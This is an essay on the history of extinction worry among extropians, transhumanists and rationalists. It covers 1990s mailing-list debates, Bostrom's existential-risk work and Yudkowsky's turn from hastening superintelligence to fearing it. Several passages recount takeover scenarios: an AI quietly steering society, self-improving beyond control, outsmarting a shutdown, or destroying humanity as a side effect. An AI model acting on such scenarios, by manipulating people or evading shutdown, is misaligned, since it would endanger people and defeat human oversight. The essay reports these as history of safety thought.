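# How worry about human extinction grew among transhumanists and rationalists, and whether pessimism kept it alive

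## Who were the transhumanists, the rationalists and the New Atheists?

Transhumanism, the rationalist community and New Atheism are movements that developed largely on the internet between the late 1980s and the late 2000s. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to go beyond biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The rationalists (no relation to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes) are a community of bloggers and readers around the website LessWrong. They try to reason more clearly, and many think advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The New Atheists were a handful of bestselling authors who publicly attacked religion as false and harmful, and they had a very large online following.

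The movements had some members in common. Several transhumanists of the 1990s went on to start or inspire the rationalist community, and two thirds of the LessWrong users who answered a 2023 survey called themselves atheists. New Atheism was by far the largest of the three around 2010 but had faded by the end of that decade, while the rationalists, always a much smaller group, gained money and influence.

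### The transhumanists

Modern transhumanism took shape around the magazine *Extropy*. Max More, a British philosophy student in Los Angeles, and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue in 1988, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). The title was coined to mean the opposite of entropy, and the magazine's followers called themselves extropians. They opened an email list in 1991 and held their first conference in 1994. More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, according to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), and made "dynamic optimism" and "boundless expansion" principles of the group. Most extropians were libertarians who wanted little or no government. More (1997) ended *Extropy Institute information*, a notice to the mailing list, with the extropian greeting "Upward and Outward!" and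 gave the group's goals as longer life, greater intelligence, space settlement and the development of AI.

There were never many extropians. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper *The Observer*, put the group at about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people following the list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The extropians are important because of who was on the list. According to Tabarrok's *a double feature on the extropians* (2023), prominent members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then very young.

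Two ideas the extropians discussed come up throughout the later history. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The Singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the world change too fast to foresee. In 2000 Yudkowsky was still trying to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible.

Bostrom wanted something more respectable than a libertarian mailing list. In February 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce launched the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of any politics. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) said it aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Two months later, in a message about the movement's new founding statement, Bostrom's *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), he gave a short definition for use in conversation: "we can and should use technology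 to overcome our biological limitations".

He also supplied the term "existential risk", which became central to much of the later worry. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but can never again achieve what they once could have. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Bostrom agreed that a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible, but he classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study existential risks.

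### The rationalists

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about systematic errors in judgement and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky wrote there almost continuously until 2009. His essays on reasoning, science, ethics and AI, known as the Sequences, became the community's founding texts. In February 2009 he used them to launch LessWrong, a site where anyone could post. In 2013 Scott Alexander, a popular LessWrong writer, started the blog *Slate Star Codex*, which drew away much of the community's attention. *Astral Codex Ten* succeeded it in 2021.

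The community uses "rationality" to mean both forming true beliefs and acting so as to get what one wants. To form true beliefs, its members rely on probability theory, especially Bayes' theorem, a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The community's site also led its readers to AI, and the two subjects were linked from the start because Yudkowsky worked on both. He and others set out to solve the problem now called alignment: making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. The early texts use the term "Friendly AI".

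LessWrong's surveys give a rough idea of the community's size. In 2013, 1,636 people answered, a quarter of whom had found the site through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction. In 2016, 3,060 people answered. These are minimum figures because they leave out readers who didn't answer, but they suggest thousands or tens of thousands of people rather than millions.

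Effective altruism, the movement to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, developed alongside the rationalists and got its name in 2011. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 22 percent of respondents called themselves effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 that share had fallen to 8 percent.

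### The New Atheists

New Atheism formed around four authors and their books: Sam Harris's *The End of Faith* (2004), Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* (2006), Daniel Dennett's *Breaking the Spell* (2006) and Christopher Hitchens's *God Is Not Great* (2007). The journalist Gary Wolf gave them the label in the magazine *Wired* in November 2006, the same month *Overcoming Bias* opened, and did not mean it as a compliment. After the four men filmed a two-hour conversation in 2007, people began calling them the Four Horsemen.

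Transworld, the British publisher, advertises the 2025 paperback of Dawkins's *The God Delusion* as a four-million-copy bestseller. New Atheism was also popular online. *Why New Atheism Failed* (2024), a hostile essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the mid-2000s as a time when "atheism ruled the internet". Alexander, whose politics are quite different, remembers the same thing in his 2019 Slate Star Codex essay *New Atheism*. He describes computer-game forums with two boards for off-topic talk, one for atheism versus religion and the other for everything else. A student's 2005 website about a Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody of creationism, received tens of millions of visitors, and the book that followed sold over 100,000 copies. Reddit's atheism forum ranked above its news forum.

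### Where the three movements meet

| Year | Transhumanism and existential risk | Rationalists and effective altruists | New Atheism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | First issue of *Extropy* | | |
| 1991 | Extropians' email list opens | | |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association | | |
| 2002 | Bostrom defines existential risk | | |
| 2004 | | | *The End of Faith* |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | | Flying Spaghetti Monster |
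| 2006 | | *Overcoming Bias*; the Sequences begin | *The God Delusion*; *Wired* coins the label |
| 2007 | | | *God Is Not Great* |
| 2009 | Revised Transhumanist Declaration | LessWrong | |
| 2011–12 | | Effective altruism gets its name | Hitchens dies; online interest peaks |
| 2013–14 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | *Slate Star Codex* | |
| 2016 | | LessWrong survey draws 3,060 answers | Online interest in clear decline |
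| 2023 | | OpenAI's board, with some rationalist influence, briefly removes its chief executive | Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the "fifth Horseman", becomes a Christian |
| 2026 | | LessWrong still active | |

The rationalist movement grew largely out of transhumanism. Hanson and Yudkowsky went straight from the extropians' mailing list to blogging, and Bostrom took the same concerns into a university. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a scholarly history of the study of existential risk, gives a similar account, in which a transhumanist outlook united the field in the 2000s and effective altruism brought it wider interest and support after 2009.

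New Atheism is more loosely connected to the other two movements, through shared readers and habits of argument more than shared leaders. The extropians had rejected religion and dogma well before Dawkins's book, and the rationalists mostly took atheism for granted. None of the Four Horsemen founded a rationalist institution, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson became a figurehead of New Atheism.

### Two kinds of pessimism

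People often call the rationalists pessimists, but the word covers two separate beliefs. Pessimism about the default is the belief that things will end badly unless someone acts. Pessimism about success is the belief that things will probably end badly even if people do act. A doctor who says an infection is fatal without antibiotics is pessimistic about the default, but is pessimistic about success only if she also expects the antibiotics to fail.

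People can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is if nobody works to prevent it, yet disagree about how much that work would help. Suppose Anna puts the chance at 80 percent if nobody tries and 10 percent if capable people try hard, while Ben puts it at 80 and 75. Rationalists like to state a p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This single figure doesn't show such disagreements, because it already includes a guess about how much people will do. If Anna thinks a serious effort is as likely as not, her p(doom) is 45 percent, halfway between 80 and 10. Carl, whose figures are 50 and 40, makes the same guess about effort and also arrives at 45, though he thinks effort would change little.

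Neither belief settles how good the future would be if the catastrophe did not happen. A person can expect disaster by default and also think that a good outcome would be better than anything in history. Most of the transhumanists who worried about extinction seem to have thought so. Six years after his paper on existential risks, Bostrom published "Letter from Utopia", in which an inhabitant of the far future describes a life without ageing or suffering and begs the people of the present to make it possible. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described the prospect of building almost anything atom by atom, founded an institute the same year to prepare the world for that technology and its dangers. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009), the revised creed of Bostrom's association, by then renamed Humanity+, begins with the hope of overcoming ageing and "our confinement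 to planet Earth". Its third article, quoted here from the reprint *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential*, warns that humanity could plausibly lose "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable", above all through the misuse of new technologies.

These statements come from leaders and drafting committees, and it is harder to tell what ordinary members believed. The closest thing to a poll of them is a survey that the World Transhumanist Association released in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took this to mean that a large minority was happy to promote technologies it expected to do great harm. That interpretation depends heavily on the word "cataclysmic", which some respondents may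 have taken to mean only a violent upheaval. The answer also does not show whether respondents thought anyone could steer the change, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of pessimism.

This hope is part of the definition of existential risk, because a lost future counts as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction only if it would have been worth a great deal. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the field's dominant approach for measuring disaster by the value humanity would lose. They argue that this measure depends on transhumanist ideals and on an ethics that gives great weight to the far future, which most people do not share. Whether or not their criticism is right, the people they describe fear extinction largely because they expect humanity's future to be so good if it survives.

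### The puzzle

Around 2010, New Atheism looked like the most promising of these movements, with famous authors and millions of readers. Alexander collected search trends, traffic figures for atheist websites and word counts from *The New York Times*. Most of the measures that tracked the movement in its activist years peaked around 2012 and were falling by about 2016. These figures measure attention, not belief, and religion was slowly declining, as the movement wanted. According to Slate Star Codex, Christians fell from about 80 percent of Americans in 2000 to 70 percent in 2018, while the share without religion rose from about 15 to 25 percent.

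The rationalists grew in influence, but there is little good evidence that their membership grew. LessWrong's 2023 survey drew 558 responses, down from 3,060 in 2016, though turnout may depend on how hard the organisers promote it. Over the same years, the movement steered hundreds of millions of dollars to companies, research laboratories and think tanks, with support from technology founders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

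Pessimism is one possible explanation. The New Atheists thought religion was doing terrible harm, yet many of them, as Alexander recalls it, assumed that it would disappear as civilisation advanced. The rationalists who worried about AI expected progress to end in disaster without a deliberate effort to prevent it. Perhaps a movement that expects to lose by default has more reason to keep going than one that expects to win. Comparing two movements is thin support for this hypothesis, because they also differed in their subject, their donors and the kind of work they offered their members. The kind of pessimism also matters, since Anna has an obvious reason to keep working and Ben has much less.

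## How did the technological optimists of the 1990s come to discuss human extinction?

The worry about machines is much older than the extropians. Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of it starts in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would one day replace people as the dominant agents on the planet. The modern version comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. By 1970 he was warning that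 switching off the power might not work, because the machine would outsmart its owners.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined machines the size of bacteria that could build copies of themselves out of whatever they touched. They would not need intelligence to be dangerous. If they escaped, they could outcompete living things and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler also expected the technology to end scarcity and repair ageing bodies.

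Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the Singularity famous in a 1993 essay for a NASA conference. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed physical extinction as one possible result and thought there might be scarier ones.

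### Optimism as a principle

The extropians read all this as members of a movement that had made optimism one of its principles. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, explained the slogan "Best do it so!" to newcomers. Its letters stood for boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which is the libertarian idea that good order can arise without anyone in charge. By the time of More's *Principles of Extropy* (2003), dynamic optimism had become "practical optimism". More wanted people to expect good results because the expectation would spur them to act, and he rejected both blind faith in progress and "stagnant pessimism".

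This is optimism about success, so an extropian could follow the rule and still think the outcome would be terrible if nobody acted. The general mood was sunnier than that, though. The Observer (1995) described members as fighting "all that doomy stuff about finite resources". Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition* (2025) quotes Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, for which Hanson was interviewed. He remembered going to extropian parties in big houses in Palo Alto, where the guests thought they could see where the future was going and that "other people didn't get it". His wife found the ideas badly presented and a little weird.

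Besides More, Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the mailing list included Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who worked on digital money long before it was popular. Tabarrok, in *a double feature on the extropians*, calls them the three likely candidates for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also lists Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as members.

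The public archive begins in 1996, five years after the list opened, so it can't show who first raised the subject of extinction. It holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, on topics ranging from Mars to cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). A few threads about disaster are good evidence of which arguments were circulating, but they don't reliably indicate how many members were worried.

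### The argument about AI in 1996

In August 1996 a member called David Musick predicted that technology would produce very advanced life forms and that existing life would have little chance against them. Peter Voss, who later became an AI entrepreneur, answered "I'll die trying" in a thread he named *Controlling AI*. Voss wanted breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology "before AI outsmarts us totally", so that people would know what purposes to give it. Anders Sandberg, then a student in Sweden, replied that a flexible machine would probably change whatever goals it started with. A day later he suggested raising an AI like a child so that it would pick up human values.

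More, the president of the Extropy Institute, also took the danger seriously. When another member asked whether people would rather live on through their genes or their ideas, More answered that he wanted to live on himself. He promised to encourage AI researchers to build in values that would make their systems less likely to destroy humans, which people now call alignment. He expected most of the money to go into specialised systems, for air traffic control or drug discovery, but thought that somebody would eventually combine them just to prove it was possible. In a second message that day, he warned that AIs in computer networks could have "massive extortionary power" even without bodies.

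Hanson thought More was paying too much attention to values and too little to institutions. He wrote that tall people refrain from slaughtering short people mainly because laws deter them and they need short people in various ways, rather than out of affection. He argued that AIs that owned property and had allies among nations and companies would have similar reasons to behave. He thought people should fear AIs that could do their jobs better for less money. A few days later, he added that if an AI turned violent, "we would hunt it down and kill it".

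Bostrom, then a student in London, did not believe the police would manage this. On 3 September he asked the list to imagine a machine a million times faster than any human brain. It could look decent while steering society with suggestions that each seemed reasonable on its own. If there were only one such machine and it were malicious, he thought it was likely that "it could annihilate humanity within decades".

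A few hours later Dan Clemmensen told him he was being too cautious. An AI could add computing power to itself, use the extra intelligence to find further improvements, and destroy humanity in weeks. Even without malice, Clemmensen wrote, unless an AI actively aimed to preserve humanity, "it's likely to destroy humanity as a side effect". He hoped such a machine would develop a morality that included looking after people, and said he was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help make that happen.

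Hanson conceded that a single mean AI far ahead of the rest of the world would have everyone at its mercy, as would anyone with a monopoly on a vastly superior weapon. But he did not expect any one AI to get that far ahead, so the AIs could police each other. Bostrom replied that a machine able to redesign itself might win the contest before anyone else realised it had begun. He doubted that the AIs would police each other even if progress were slow, because later machines would descend from the first one and might inherit its values. The first machine might be bad, he argued, because of a programming accident or because a bad group had built it. He also raised the possibility that any sufficiently intelligent being would see that it was right to annihilate humans, and wondered in brackets whether people "should perhaps let it happen" in that case.

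Eric Watt Forste gave the optimists' best answer. He argued that a superintelligence would have many projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation, so its other aims would outweigh any taste for destruction, much as the desire for money or sex usually outweighs bloodlust in people. "Perhaps I'm being an ostrich about this", he added, and asked for counterarguments. His answer works fairly well against Bostrom's malicious machine, but less well against Clemmensen's, which has no taste for destruction and would need human cooperation only until it could do everything itself.

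### Grey goo and the Great Filter

Later that September, members of the list discussed Hanson's idea of the Great Filter. Nobody has seen signs of aliens spreading through space, although the visible universe holds an enormous number of stars. Hanson inferred that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that settles other stars must be extremely hard. Humanity is already past the hard step if it was the origin of life, but if it is still to come, something stops almost every civilisation at about humanity's present stage. Hanson wrote that people would then have only a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of ever starting a wave of settlement. Settling space was one of the extropians' main goals, so he called this "a truly terrifying prospect" for them. He concluded that they should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios".

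Nanotechnology was still the most vivid disaster for many of them. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, had raised the idea of licensing the most dangerous machines. Sandberg replied that strict control would not work in the long run, because there were no obvious bottlenecks like those in making nuclear weapons. He was worried enough to suggest that people "get the hell away from Earth" before the technology arrived. In November another member hoped that nanotechnology would spread to many countries, as the atomic bomb had, so that each could deter the others. Eugene Leitl replied that "the entire biosphere will be slime" and thought that at best a few people might survive inside a moving shield of defensive machines. Musick, who had set off the argument about AI in August, now feared that more advanced beings would destroy humans for their matter and energy, and wrote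 in *Transforming Ourselves*, "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect".

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same danger. He warned that careless talk could lead the United Nations to ban research into nanotechnology and AI. A ban, he argued, would drive the work into secret laboratories, which would make grey goo or a dictatorship more likely. It would also delay the technology, and each hour of delay meant another six thousand deaths that the technology could have prevented. That is roughly the number of people who die each hour worldwide from all causes. At that point, Yudkowsky wanted the technology developed carefully because of the risk of extinction, but also quickly because ageing and disease were killing people every day.

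Nanotechnology gradually became less frightening. In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas first tried to calculate the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. He found that replicators eating the biosphere would give off heat, so faster ones would be easier to detect. Those slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology did not require self-replicating machines and that its deliberate use to make weapons was the greater worry. By then Drexler's reputation was suffering. Finney (2004), in *Wired article on Drexler*, told the list about a "sad article" on his decline, which included a public dispute with Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who thought such machines were impossible. The dispute was never settled, but the extropians were now more likely to see AI as the main danger.

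### How soon?

The extropians expected to live to see most of this. In 1995 seven futurists, including Drexler and Szabo, predicted dates for advances such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would eat asteroids. A later assessment found that Drexler's dates were the furthest off. He had expected complete nanotechnological assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients and a large economy beyond Earth by 2026, and none of these exists. He had done much better in 1986, when he forecast a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. The roboticist Hans Moravec, another hero of the movement, predicted in *Wired* that robots would be as smart as people by 2040 and would then displace them. This did not worry him because, according to the headline recorded in Elon University's database of such forecasts, "the Robots Will Love Us".

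In September 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the prediction of a Singularity by inviting Vinge to defend it on the list. He later put fifteen of the messages on his website. Extinction hardly comes up in them, because the members were mostly arguing about how fast change would come.

Yudkowsky had illustrated how fast progress could become. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and computers then become good enough to take over the research. The first doubling after that takes two years. The computers doing the research now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so on paper computing power becomes infinite within that time.

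Hanson asked why nothing like this had happened already. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without making computers improve three times as fast. He doubted anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if companies hired twice as many chip designers next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. He gave a simpler reason for believing in the Singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it". He thought he would need five years, given an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and enough computing power to match a human brain.

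Vinge was less sure. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up trying to get a precise theory from him and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would follow once there were superhumans. But speed mattered a great deal for the danger, because Hanson's AIs could police each other only if none pulled far ahead, and on Yudkowsky's curve a lead of a few months could be decisive.

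### Bostrom turns the worry into a subject

Muehlhauser credits the list with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is the clearest case. He complained in it that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about threats to human survival, and he sorted those threats into four classes:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life.
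- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to develop further, for instance because they have used up the resources they would need to rebuild.
- **Shrieks** are futures in which advanced technology arrives but serves only a very narrow set of aims, such as those of a single dictator.
- **Whimpers** are slow declines in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything people now value.

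Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability, but warned readers not to take the order too seriously. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that the world is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and accidental grey goo sixth. His example of bad programming was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this without malice. Clemmensen had made the same point in a mailing-list reply six years earlier.

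Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He proposed that people try to control the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, rather than stop inventing things. In *Transhumanist Values* he wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", although More had founded the movement on optimism.

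Few scholars followed at first. Bostrom (2009) counted only three serious recent books and one major paper on the subject. The philosopher John Leslie, whose book Hanson had recommended to the list, estimated a 30 percent chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries. The astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century.

"Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom published in 2003, begins by arguing for settling space quickly, because stars are burning energy that nobody uses. He estimated that if each star in the local group of galaxy clusters could support ten billion people, humanity loses about a hundred trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them. That is far more than Yudkowsky's figure of six thousand deaths an hour.

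Yet Bostrom concluded that people who want the greatest total happiness should put safety far ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, making humanity's survival one percentage point more likely would be worth a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1 percent of that time. No realistic safety measure would take nearly that long. The result depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares only about people already alive has a much stronger reason to hurry, since those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late.

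### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

Safety can look like a good investment even without any future people. Suppose a project would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the sum is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives saved in expectation.

"In expectation" means on average if the project could be repeated many times. The project would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and would otherwise make no difference. If it cost a billion dollars, that would be $1,250 per life saved in expectation, whereas American regulators will spend several million dollars to prevent one death. Counting a hundred trillion future people as well would raise the expected number of lives saved to about ten billion.

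The usual objection is that this way of reasoning can justify anything if the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and says he will use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if you multiply the lives by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, you may conclude that you should hand it over. If you still refuse, he can threaten to kill more people.

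Defenders of the calculation reply that one in 10,000 is not a tiny probability of that sort. It is roughly an American's chance of dying on the road in a given year, and people reasonably wear seat belts to reduce that risk. If 10,000 people worked on the project, each could claim only a one in 100 million chance of saving the world, or 80 lives in expectation, but people vote in national elections at similar odds of deciding the result.

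This is a good answer to the mugger, though it does not explain where the 0.01 came from. A regulator can count road deaths before and after a seat-belt law, but nobody can run history twice to see whether a research institute made extinction less likely. Some projects could make it more likely by speeding up the technology they study. The sum shows that a small reduction in risk would be worth a lot of money, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular project would achieve one.

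### The case against caution

Other extropians thought the greater danger was that frightened governments would stop progress. One prominent opponent of theirs was Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned *Wired* readers that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. More replied with "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future".

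More turned this into a general rule in 2004, around the time of an online conference that his Extropy Institute held against restrictions on medical research. The announcement, *Support our future*, declared that nobody should have "absolute power and authority to hinder scientific and medical advances". More objected to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against a serious threat even before scientists have fully established it. He argued that following it meant counting the harm a new technology might do and ignoring the harm of going without it. For example, if a regulator delays a good drug by five years, accident statistics do not include the patients who die in the meantime.

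Max More's alternative, the proactionary principle, treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on science over public fears, consider the restriction's drawbacks and the opportunities lost, and keep the measure in proportion to the size and probability of the harm. According to Metanexus' *More, Max*, he started from a concern that Bostrom could also have expressed, that technology was advancing faster than people's ways of thinking about the future.

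More and Bostrom disagreed about trial and error. More's principle suits drugs and machines whose makers can correct them after some people are hurt. Bostrom had written in 2002 that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", because no one would survive them. More's test leaves some room for this, since a harm as large as extinction would justify a large precaution even at a modest probability. In practice they differed over how probable extinction was and whether governments could be trusted with the precautions.

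The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission essentially complete. Hanson and Yudkowsky started *Overcoming Bias* the same year. By then Yudkowsky feared the superintelligence he had once wanted to hasten. More gave a less triumphant account of the institute in 2023, when he told Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money had founded it, before Silicon Valley gave millions to the organisations that grew out of the movement. In January 2026 Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had met online to debate the future of AI again. The mailing list also stayed active after the institute closed, and in April 2026 John Clark sent it a message with the subject line "Human extinction outlook".

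## Why did Eliezer Yudkowsky turn from hastening superintelligence to fearing it?

At seventeen, Yudkowsky told the extropians about his new web page, "Staring Into The Singularity", in a message headed *Sites* (1996). The page included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had left school in eighth grade, and a passage in one of Vinge's books had persuaded him to spend the rest of his life working toward the Singularity. About six years after the message, he decided that his plan would have killed everyone.

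Much of the rationalists' pessimism about AI comes from Yudkowsky's change of mind. He left a good record of it, because he argued in public on mailing lists throughout and then described his mistakes in a series of essays in September 2008. The essays rely on his memory, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he couldn't stand reading his old writing and wasn't sure in what order, or even in which year, some of the events happened. But many of the old messages survive, and they mostly support his account.

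### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky's plan to hasten superintelligence rested on his belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he traced this belief to his parents, who used to tell him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who said this did not understand intelligence. When someone later objected that a superintelligence might not be moral, he thought they were making the same mistake. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, so he was sure that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality".

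In 1997 he tried to make the conclusion inescapable with an argument that he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect any decision. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, and people need a superintelligence to find it for them. With p as the probability that life has a meaning, the sum is

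value of building = p × (value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is always zero, so only the first one matters, however small p is.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky told the list he was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure "that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". He would accept the death of the entire human race if it gave birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0 or 90 percent. So he had considered the danger that Clemmensen raised on the same list in 1996, but did not think it was a reason to stop.

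Yudkowsky had a more practical argument for people who did want to live. Yudkowsky (1998) pointed out that destroying the world takes fewer resources as technology improves, until a single person with nanotechnology could do it. He thought no group could prevent this for long, because any group big enough to control the technology would contain someone who cheated. In March 1999 he put humanity's chances at 30 percent at most, as quoted in a mailing-list reply by a member called den Otter. He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for a self-improving AI and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. He also thought it by no means certain that superintelligent AIs would be more hostile than humans who had become superintelligent. "I really don't think we can afford to be choosy", he wrote. In another reply that day, den Otter answered that people must be choosy, and that a rational person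 would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself.

Yudkowsky was therefore pessimistic about the default well before he feared AI, and superintelligence was his proposed rescue.

The following month he started a mailing list for people who wanted to help. Yudkowsky's announcement, *LIST* (1999), is dated 5 April and set the opening for 11 April. (His charter says "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a slip, since 11 March was a Thursday.) The Singularitarians, as he called them, wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He complained that nobody on the extropians' list had the resources to do anything, and he hoped to attract internet tycoons. The movement already had more brains than money, so he would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who was slightly interested. He also banned several subjects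 from the new list, including philosophy, ethics and whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but they had to take any longer discussion back to the extropians' list.

His strategy was just as hurried. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed an AI that would begin below human level and repeatedly redesign itself. Volunteers around the world would write the core software in the open, and a new industry would grow up around it. He wanted the AI finished by 2010, or preferably 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted Singularitarians to oppose or evade the rules. The plan also called for a nonprofit, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute was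 meant to build a superintelligence quickly, though it later became the organisation that did most to publicise the danger of one.

### A donor who might prefer to live

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes Yudkowsky's first doubt, which came in 2000 as a small technical problem. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should not have reason to regret it.

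In the 1997 argument, such a preference doesn't count, because a meaningless world scores zero whatever happens to the people in it. Suppose a superintelligence has an even chance of finding a true morality, with a result worth 100, and otherwise kills everyone. If killing everyone counts as zero, the expected value of building the superintelligence is +50. If it counts as −1,000 because people wanted to live, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450.

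Yudkowsky kept the plan at the time without redoing the calculation, but he looked for a fallback, a morality that programmers could write into an AI in case it failed to find one by itself. He called this Friendly AI. His *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, was more than 270 pages long and carried endorsements from Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he had seen Friendly AI as a plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". His April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of the movement's beliefs, supports this. In it he wrote that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical, marked that belief "(probably true)", and remarked that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He had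 dropped the idea of developing the AI in the open, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

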